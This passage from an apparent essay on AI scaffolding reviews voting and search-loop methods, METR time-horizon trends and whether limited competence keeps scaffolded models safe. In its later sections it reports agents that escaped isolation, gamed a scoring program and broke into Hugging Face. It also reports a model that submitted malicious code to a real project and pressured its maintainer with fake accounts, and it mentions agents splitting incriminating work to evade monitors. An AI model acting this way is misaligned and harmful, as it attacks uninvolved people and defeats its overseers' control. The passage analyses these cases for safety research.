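The effect of the voting follows from a short argument. Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k + j votes to j. It has probability pᵏ⁺ʲ(1 − p)ʲ. If every vote in the sequence is switched, the wrong answer wins, with probability pʲ(1 − p)ᵏ⁺ʲ. Dividing one by the other gives (p/(1 − p))ᵏ for every value of j, so these are the odds that the right answer wins. As a probability:

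P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With 99% accuracy per reply, the 20-disk puzzle comes out like this:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of no errors in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 to 4 makes a wrong move about a hundred times less likely and adds only about one call per move, so k needs to grow only slowly as the task gets longer. A puzzle with thirty disks takes more than a billion moves, and k = 6 would solve it without error 99.9% of the time.

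Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, and set k to 3. They had estimated from sample moves that 3 was the smallest lead with at least a 95% chance of success. By the formula, that chance requires about 99.6% accuracy per reply, so the model must have been somewhat more accurate than in the table. The run finished all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

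Filtering out suspicious replies helped because the errors were not fully independent. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. The filter also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

The small steps matter as much as the votes. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, fully correct replies would be so rare that the run would cost roughly 20,000 times as much. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that majority voting helped only slightly when models added up the values of many words in one call. Starting every call without a history also prevents self-conditioning, because no prompt contains a rejected answer.

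### What voting requires

MAKER worked under very favorable conditions. The prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, and the researchers had already divided the work into single moves. On nearly every move, the model's most likely answer was the correct one, and errors in separate replies were largely independent. Correct replies for the same move matched exactly, so the software could count votes by checking which replies were identical.

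Some office work nearly meets these conditions, such as sorting a million letters into categories by written rules, or updating a ledger in which each balance depends on the one before. When the rules are completely precise, an ordinary program is cheaper and more reliable. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve their puzzle too, and say they chose it to test how far models can be scaled. Voting should be most useful for steps that need some understanding of language but have a definite answer.

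Most of the tasks people give agents do not meet these conditions. Someone repairing unfamiliar software, or breaking into a computer network, learns what the next step should be from the results of the last one. There may be several good next steps, which splits the votes, or the model may not know any. Voting also makes a correct decision less likely when the most popular answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of a correct decision to 16%.

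Shared mistakes are common. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, an agent's attempts at the same task usually all succeeded or all failed. The failed businesses in Vending-Bench suggest the same problem. If a scaffold had asked several copies of an agent why the worker could not stock the machine, they might well all have blamed the supplier. One shared mistake like this is enough to ruin a million-step task, however reliable the other steps are.

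Meyerson and colleagues propose extending their method by rewording the prompt for each vote or using different models, which could make errors less alike. A model could also judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. They also tried a version in which some calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication has one right answer and well-known ways of dividing it, so this is a small step towards open-ended work. Chen and colleagues describe a looser form of the idea, in which a planner gives each sub-goal its own limited context so that an error in one is less likely to spread to the others.

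MAKER weakens the competence reply's assumption that a scaffold adds almost no competence. GPT-4.1 mini could not have written a million correct moves in one reply, and software made it reliable without changing its weights. A model trained only to predict could probably fill the same role, since each call resembles a short question with worked instructions. But the software only helped the model carry out a plan that people had supplied. When no plan exists, or the plan fails and the agent has to work out why, the scaffold still relies on the model's judgment.

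## Search loops: a model that proposes and an evaluator that selects

Voting on single steps works only if a model gives the right answer more often than any wrong one. A search loop can work with a model that is wrong 99% of the time, because the loop needs only one right answer and a program that can identify it.

### The algorithm

In its simplest form, the loop takes a few lines:

```
best = starting attempt
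repeat for a set number of rounds:
    candidates = 512 separate replies from model(task + best)
    scores = evaluator(each candidate)
    if the highest score is at least the score of best:
        best = the candidate with that score
show best
```

The evaluator is a program or model that scores the candidates. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) ran this loop with 512 replies per round and kept only the best candidate and its score between rounds. Most other systems use evolutionary search, which stores many earlier candidates and puts a selection of them into each prompt.

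Suppose an orchestra wants the cheapest order in which to fly between 20 cities. The model suggests an order, the evaluator adds up the fares, and the software puts the cheapest order so far into the next prompt. That prompt could ask for another possible order without mentioning price, and the total would still fall over time because the software keeps only improvements. If a programmer reversed the comparison of scores, the same model with the same prompt would drift towards the most expensive order. The selection rule steers the search towards the goal, so the model does not need to have any goals.

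A goal coded into the evaluator can't lose its influence during a long run or be left out of a summary, because the code stays the same. But a programmer again has to express the goal as a number, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped to avoid with goals written in natural language. The search will select high-scoring proposals even when they don't do what the programmer intended.

### The arithmetic of many tries

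If each independent try is right with probability p, the chance of at least one right answer in n tries is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that is right 1% of the time has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of giving at least one right answer in 300 tries. If its chance of being right on each try is a small number p, it needs about 3/p tries to reach 95%.

The evaluator then has to pick out that answer. Suppose it accepts every right answer, along with a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is:

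p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If p and f are both 1%, about half of what the evaluator accepts is wrong. More tries don't change that share, because right and wrong acceptances grow in proportion. On average, 300 tries produce about three of each, and 30,000 tries produce about 300 of each.

| Chance that one try is right | Tries for a 95% chance of a right answer | Accepted answers that are right, if f = 1% | Accepted answers that are right, if f = 0.01% |
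|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1% | 50% |

The evaluator's error rate has to be well below the model's success rate, so a weaker model needs a stricter evaluator. Adding a second check can make the evaluator much stricter. If two checks each pass 1% of wrong answers and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would pass 0.01%.

Putting the best candidate back into the prompt can help more than extra tries. Suppose a good solution needs five improvements in order, and each reply has a 1% chance of containing the next one. If the chances multiply, a single reply contains all five about once in 10 billion tries. If the score rises after each improvement, the loop needs about 100 tries per improvement, or 500 in total. Errors don't compound, because a bad step wastes only one try before the software goes back to the last good version.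 The advantage disappears if the evaluator can only pass or fail a finished solution.

### FunSearch

FunSearch made the first discoveries on open mathematical problems with a language model (Google DeepMind, 2023). *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) describes its work on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid, with three possible values per coordinate, in which no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

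The researchers wrote a program that builds a set by adding points in order of priority, and the model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. The evaluator ran the program, checked the set for lines and counted its points. Each of the paper's results took on the order of a million samples, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512 points.

Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, the better one second, followed by the header of a third version labelled as an improvement, so the model only had to continue the file. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's models as relatively small and "solely trained on code". By that description, they were non-agentic under the definition used here. One of them, the open model StarCoder, did not match the main model's best results but did improve on the best published lower bound for how fast cap sets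 grow with dimension. This is good evidence that software can get new and useful results from a model that only predicts.

FunSearch needed both the model and the loop. In a search for a related structure with 3,003 elements, it found the complete structure in two of five runs, while repeated sampling from the original prompt never found it. When the researchers replaced the model with random edits to the code, the search was still at least 240 elements short after more than 50 million programs. The random edits still did better than the researchers had expected, which they took as a sign of how much the hand-written program and the selection contributed.

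### Repeated sampling

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) studied the even simpler method of asking a model the same question many times, without feeding anything back. It mainly measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right.

On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Each attempt was a complete run in an agent scaffold, so repeated sampling can be applied to an existing agent as well as to a single model call. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

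A programmer could expect a success rate below 56% on a new bug, because the benchmark's own grading tests identified the successful attempts. A programmer would usually have to write such tests first.

Coverage also rose for models trained only to predict text. Pythia-160M, a tiny base model, got 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems right with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found over 90% of it sound, but those answers came from a much stronger model on easier problems.

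### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, can change whole files of code rather than one short function. It uses stronger models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro in the original version), and its prompts include earlier programs with their scores. As a result, it needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The evaluator ran each candidate search program, rounded the numbers in the program's answer to avoid small errors, and counted the multiplications. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20%.

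Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve at Google, with a simulator of the company's data centres as the evaluator. It found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The simulator let the system fail thousands of times without disrupting a real data centre.

The team tested the models without the loop by giving them the same starting program every time. The results were significantly worse on both problems tested, multiplying matrices and packing spheres around a central sphere. The matrix program had needed 15 successive changes, which is consistent with the calculation about improvements in sequence.

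By September 2026, a small open model in the simple loop could match or beat AlphaEvolve on some of the problems AlphaEvolve had worked on. Beck and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The loop reached a sum of 2.635983085, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863, after 14 rounds (7,168 replies) and less than five hours on eight processors. Its result was a record among published methods, but it beat the previous record by less than one part in a hundred million. Sampling the same model repeatedly from the original program did not reach the top score.

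A different open model beat AlphaEvolve on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős but fell short of the best published result. The loop made no significant difference on a third problem, about sums and differences of sets. A third model found its best solution to that problem in the second round, and its result was well below AlphaEvolve's.

### Evolution against plain sampling at equal cost

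Many papers compare evolutionary search with independent sampling by giving each method the same number of candidates. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, point out that this favours evolution. Evolutionary prompts contain earlier programs, so in the paper's data each candidate used on average 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample.

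Oved and colleagues reanalysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks, all with GPT-5 mini, and gave plain sampling the same number of tokens. Of the 15 combinations of method and task, evolution won 11 by 5% or less and was slightly behind in one. It won the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, by 23 to 28%. This problem asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. They explain that good solutions to it keep improving with further edits, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. The comparison probably understates evolution's advantage, because it ended when the independent samples ran out, while the evolutionary runs were still improving.

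*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares search methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, on four of the nine. A simple method that showed the model some of its earlier working programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Because of the expense, ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so the exact counts could easily change with more runs.

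Their more important finding is that people can improve the results by changing how they set up the search. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 with the same budget.

Iteration seems to help more in chip design. In *CoEvoP&R* (2026), one-shot sampling shortened the wiring by 7.2% and a basic evolutionary search by 14.2%. Both used 24 full evaluations, but the evolutionary search took nearly twice as much processor time.

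These results are consistent with each other if, on many tasks, most of the improvement comes from repeated sampling and a good evaluator, and iteration adds a lot only where the evaluator can give credit for partial progress. The model also matters. *LEVI* (2026) tested a search system with and without its larger models, at a total cost of 50 cents per run. Removing them made little difference on two scheduling problems but lowered the score on a load-balancing problem from 63.9 to 57.2.

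### Can a model be its own evaluator?

A loop that needs a hand-written evaluator for every task is much less general than an agent. If models could reliably evaluate their own answers, the same loop would work for almost any task.

Brown and colleagues got discouraging results when they tried to select right answers from many samples. With 100 samples per problem from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage (the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples) was 82.9% on the mathematics problems, and with 10,000 it was 98.4%. They then picked one answer per problem by majority vote, by the score of a separate model trained to judge answers, or by both together. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly, so they still picked a wrong answer more than half the time.

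Newer systems do better. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes Aletheia, which pairs a proof generator with a verifier that reads the proofs in ordinary language and reports any flaws to the generator. In a February 2026 challenge, Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week, the best result in the challenge. It is hard to tell how much the verifier helped without a score for the generator alone.

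This approach may work because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. But a model can approve a wrong answer for the same reason it produced it. If a model wrongly treats a lemma as true in all cases, it may write a proof that relies on the lemma and then approve the proof. The fraction f would be close to 100% for the wrong answers this model tends to give. A different model, or a test that runs the answer, is less likely to repeat the mistake.

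A good non-agentic predictor could serve well as the evaluator. Someone could sample 300 plans from another model and ask a predictor such as Scientist AI how likely each one is to succeed. This is Karnofsky's 2011 formula with the sampled plans in place of the set A. A more accurate predictor would be more useful for this purpose, unless its developers stopped it from answering such questions.

### How search loops fail

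The most striking failures come from evaluators with a loophole. One task in *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) was to schedule database transactions so that they finish quickly. The best program scored about four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. The evaluator checked that the schedule listed no transaction twice, but not that it listed them all.

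Two of that method's 40 runs found this loophole, so a researcher who ran the search once would probably have missed it. Once a program exploits such a loophole, selection spreads the exploit. In the worst run that the later token study examined, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same one. When the team counted only complete schedules, the method's advantage over plain sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

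The problem is worse than the formula for f suggests when the evaluator gives a numerical score. The loop keeps the highest-scoring candidate, so a single large scoring error can displace every genuine solution. With a pass-or-fail evaluator, extra tries leave the share of wrong answers unchanged.

Random errors cause a milder version of the same problem. Gideoni and colleagues used search systems to design agent scaffolds for competition mathematics and scored each design in only a few test runs. The searches picked designs that had scored well by luck, and all of them did worse on new problems than a simple majority vote.

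Tries are also less independent than the arithmetic requires. *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that repeated calls with similar prompts can return nearly identical programs, so it has the model write several different programs in one reply. Correlation between tries matters most when the model lacks a skill. A 1% average success rate could mean that the model has a 1% chance on every problem, or that it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest. In the second case, 300 tries at a problem are no better than one. Nguyen and Fithian's data on repeated attempts suggest that many long tasks are closer to the second case.

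A model may never propose a correct answer, even after many tries. The Pythia models solved none of Brown and colleagues' programming problems in 10,000 tries per problem, probably because their training data contained too little code. A model's habits can also narrow the search. In experiments on designing neural networks, *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) found that giving the model less of the planning slowed early progress but led to better designs later.

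Many goals have no easy test. Google DeepMind writes that AlphaEvolve's highest-scoring candidates in fields such as materials science are only leads, because someone still has to make and measure them. Co-Scientist, another Google DeepMind system, uses language models to generate and rank hypotheses. It suggested three existing drugs for liver scarring, and two of them worked in tests on human liver cells. Neither of the two drugs picked by an expert worked. This result is encouraging for ranking by models, but five drugs is a very small sample, and finding out which ones worked took laboratory tests.

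Even where solutions can be tested, somebody has to define the test, and this may take much longer than the afternoon it takes to write the loop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions.

### What this does to the competence reply

Search loops refute the strongest version of the competence reply, which holds that a scaffolded system can do no better than its model. StarCoder could not have produced a new mathematical result in one reply, but software that rejected nearly everything it wrote found one. The model needed no agentic training, and it did not have to recover from its mistakes because the software discarded them.

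A search loop works when a program can check answers quickly and a failed attempt has few consequences. The orchestra can compare the prices of 10,000 tours, but it cannot book them all and keep the best. Some harmful tasks meet both conditions. For example, someone with a copy of a program can privately test ways to break into it as often as they like. Failed attempts matter more when attacking a live network, because its owner may notice them.

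The formula for repeated tries then also gives the attacker's risk of detection. If each failure has a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of getting through 300 failures unnoticed is about 5%. An attacker who also has a 1% chance of success per try has roughly even odds of succeeding before the first alarm. If the chance of success per try is 0.1%, the chance of succeeding before the first alarm is about one in eleven, even with unlimited tries.

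A simulator can make failures harmless again, as it did for Google's data centres, but the results are only as good as the simulation. A builder could simulate a computer network fairly accurately, but would find it much harder to simulate how a particular company or government will react over several months. If a long plan depends on such reactions, a search loop helps little unless the evaluator, whether a model or a person, can predict them well.

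## Whether limited competence keeps a scaffolded model safe

Suppose someone puts a model in a scaffold and gives it the goal of secretly controlling a large company's computer network for a year. The agent would have to get in, stay hidden from staff looking for intruders, and change its plan whenever they lock it out of something. A scaffold can store the plan and retry failed commands, but most of the judgment has to come from the model. According to the competence reply, a non-agentic model is safe from the worst uses as long as it is bad at this kind of work.

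Skill at single questions is not enough to carry out an intrusion. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and list typical failures of agents whose models do very well on single questions, such as losing track of an earlier decision or reporting a half-finished job as done. An agent that made either mistake during an intrusion would probably get caught.

As a safety claim, however, the reply has to hold for next year's models as well as this year's, and for serious harms that don't take a year to plan.

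### How fast the limit has risen

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when the best model's 50% horizon was about an hour. It has risen quickly since then:

| Model | Figure published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
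| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. METR changed its tasks during this period, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Growth in time horizons has also sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal reports 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the latest models. Horizons grow a little over threefold in a year at the historical rate and tenfold at the latest rate. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) also gives a tenfold yearly rate for early 2026.

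Even people who follow these measurements closely have forecast results that were too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Opus 4.6 had made her forecast look much too conservative. If the November figure is right, the best models had reached the upper end of her range by then.

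METR has warned repeatedly that its tasks no longer measure the strongest models well. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) described an enlarged set of tasks that still included relatively few that the latest models could not do. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called that set "nearly saturated". When a model completes almost every task, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of long ones. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

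METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe capabilities as getting harder to measure. The growth rate of capabilities is better established than their current level. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, doubling times changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

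A defender of the competence reply can object that METR's tasks are unusually tidy, since they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. The November tests included designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

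*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons measured on work inside OpenAI and Google with those projected from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Controlling a network that people are defending is probably more like the work at these companies than like METR's tasks.

This is a good reason to expect a delay, but not a permanent limit. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the recent rate or three years at the old seven-month rate. The delay would be longer if horizons grew more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Naam found that OpenAI's horizons on real work did grow between June and October, but more slowly than those on benchmarks.

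A better response for the defender is that all these measurements are of trained agents. Reinforcement learning produced much of the recent progress in coding, so the trend partly shows how well companies have trained models to act. Nobody has published the tests needed to draw the same curve for models trained only to predict. Their limit has probably risen too, since newer ones know more and make fewer mistakes per step, but how fast it has risen is unknown.

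### Many attempts and many agents

A low success rate protects people only if failing has a downside for the attacker. Otherwise the attacker can keep trying, although this helps less than it would if each attempt were independent. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, one attempt per task would complete 50% of all the tasks, and unlimited attempts would complete only 67%.

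But METR makes only six attempts per task. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail six times in a row about 74% of the time. Given a few hundred attempts, GPT-5 might therefore complete some of the tasks it failed all six times.

Agents that share what they learn can do better than the same number of agents working separately. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three outside investigators from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

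Many of these agents had accidentally been given tasks with no valid solution, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 later joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

The group made up for several weaknesses of its members. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts that one agent, whose computing budget was running out, passed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources. The successor then assigned work to others, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own scores to get information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

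OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both conditions for successful retries therefore held for days. The agents lost little when an attempt failed, and nobody stopped them from trying again.

Defenders of the competence reply can best respond that these conditions were unusual. An AI company supplied the computing power, and OpenAI's technical report describes the model mainly responsible as an "internal-only research model prototype". Someone who can only send queries to a commercial model would struggle to run tens of thousands of agents unnoticed. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter also thought that proper monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have exposed the attack early,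 but worried that future agents might divide the incriminating work so that no single record looked alarming.

That response has some force, but it relies on monitoring and restricted access to stop the attack, since the agents' lack of skill did not.

### Harms that need few steps

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to defraud a thousand people needs only an agent that can get through a single conversation with a victim, even if it can't carry out a long plan.

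Other short tasks can do a lot of damage because of where they happen. Software projects reuse one another's code, so a malicious change to one project, known as a supply-chain attack, can reach everyone who installs it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could find a piece of protected data in a simulated network. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

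UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 runs, according to an incident report quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs. The test ran with internet access and without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its generally released models.

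A defender of the competence reply can say that harms needing only a short plan depend more on access than on skill. An agent without internet access could not have contacted the maintainer, and a maintainer who reviews changes carefully can reject a bad one. Banks and software projects also have long experience with human fraudsters and saboteurs. These points are reasonable, but they limit the competence reply to harms that need a long plan. Base models have already managed a few dozen steps in simple text games, so a scaffolded predictor may well be able to cause some of the harms that need only a short one.

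### When mistakes cause the harm

Mistakes helped cause the attack in both of these incidents, whereas according to the competence reply, mistakes are a source of safety because they make harmful plans fail.

The agents in the OpenAI test had worked out how to produce correct answers to their tasks within hours of setting up their message board. They didn't think they could use those answers, because they believed the scoring program would check how they had found each one. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not included that check. The agents spent days trying to get around the supposed check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

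Mythos 5 often claimed, mistakenly and on poor evidence, that the maintainer it was targeting was a simulated character. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took the original run from just before the model submitted the malicious code, replaced the internet with a simulation, and edited the summary of the model's earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue in some copies of the run, and in others asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

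After about four edits, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every observed run. With an additional section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said this would harm real people. For some of them, the gap between their answers and their actions was less clear when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

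The targets in these follow-up runs were simulated, and a model that noticed this might behave differently from one that believed the situation was real. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment for that reason. But the original attempt targeted a real person, so suspicion of a simulation can't explain the whole problem.

These errors did little to reduce the agents' technical skill. An agent can hack well enough to cause damage and still be bad at judging whether it should be hacking. METR's finding that models lag on tasks requiring judgment is only partly reassuring, because weak judgment may spoil a year-long plan but also makes a short, unnecessary attack more likely.

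### Whether a useful planner can be a bad agent

Non-agentic models are valuable partly because people could ask them for advice. A company planning a new factory might ask a predictor which schedule is most likely to work, what could go wrong, and what to do if the main supplier goes bankrupt. Good answers require extensive knowledge of planning and recovering from setbacks. A scaffold can send the model the same questions after every step and carry out the answers.

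Tallinn's 2011 suspicion about Karnofsky's planner applies here. If a predictor's advice is too poor to help a dangerous agent recover from a failure, it is probably also too poor to help the factory's manager, and the predictor's developers will want to fix that.

The best defense of the reply is that a model can give good advice and still act badly. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 judged the attack correctly when asked and then carried it out anyway. Their experiment concerned values more than skill, but a similar gap between advice and action seems likely for skill. A manager who asks for advice usually describes the problem clearly and leaves out irrelevant details, whereas an agent has to find the problem in a long record that includes its own mistakes. A model might know how to handle a bankrupt supplier but fail to infer from forty unanswered emails that the supplier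 has gone bankrupt.

Answering many useful questions also requires no long-term planning. A model that estimates whether a drug will bind to a protein can be valuable without being able to run a company.

Both points suggest that a model can be useful for a while before it becomes a dangerous core for an agent. The length of that period depends partly on the scaffold. The software can start a fresh context, use one call to describe the current situation, and use another to say what an expert would do about it. That makes the agent's problem more like the manager's question. The first call may still miss the important fact, but this should happen less often as prediction improves. In the long run, this will probably be the hardest objection to the competence reply to answer, though there is little direct evidence for it so far.

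### A temporary limit

The Hugging Face break-in shows that scaffolded models can be competent enough to do real harm over many steps. Cotra, one of the investigators, called it a "major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). The UK AISI test shows that a model can attempt an attack on an outsider that its instructions did not call for.

Neither case shows that someone could get the same behaviour from a model trained only to predict. The models involved had learned to complete long tasks with tools, and OpenAI describes the main one in the Hugging Face attack as highly persistent. That persistence may well have come from training, but the investigators could not determine whether it did, because they had no access to that model and the causes of the behaviour were outside the scope of their work. Anyone who cites these incidents as proof of the scaffolding argument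 assumes that agentic training made no essential difference.

Limited competence is best seen as a temporary safeguard. Agents built from models trained to act as agents can already carry out serious attacks, and they are still improving. Agents built from pure predictors are probably less competent, which may give people some extra time, but no known principle keeps them that way. Their competence depends on how accurately the model predicts, which its developers are trying to improve, and on how good the scaffold is, which the developers may not control.

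It would also be hard to tell when that time had run out. METR struggles to measure the strongest agents even though it tests them regularly, and nobody regularly tests strong predictors in good scaffolds. A developer who wants to rely on a predictor's incompetence would have to run such tests before each release, with many attempts per task and with groups of agents that share their results. A low score would be evidence of incompetence only for that version in the scaffolds tested, so the developer would need to repeat the tests when the predictor or the scaffolds improved.

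## What a non-agentic model still guarantees

If limited competence protects people only for a while, a non-agentic model needs another advantage to be worth building. Scientist AI, proposed by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, is the most developed attempt to offer one. They accept that a user could turn their model into an agent, and claim only that the model would have no goals of its own. People could then trust its predictions, including those about whether an agent's next action will do harm.

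### The parts of Scientist AI

The design starts with a dataset that records most sources as someone's claim. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements count as observed facts. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the Flat Earth Society writes on its page that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, and the dataset records only that the society wrote this in 2025.

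A base model learns to continue a threatening letter as its writer would, but in Scientist AI's data the letter is only evidence about the writer. The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes the change as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

The model, called the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training aims for the predictor that fits the data and has a short description. As a non-agentic model, the Predictor never receives a reward for the effects of its answers.

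Suppose the Predictor forecasts that a bank will probably fail, and customers who read the forecast withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. A developer who rewarded the model for forecasts that came true would be rewarding it for causing the failure. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by barring developers from using the outcome to adjust the current Predictor or to choose between saved versions of it. Developers may still add the failure to the dataset for a later Predictor.

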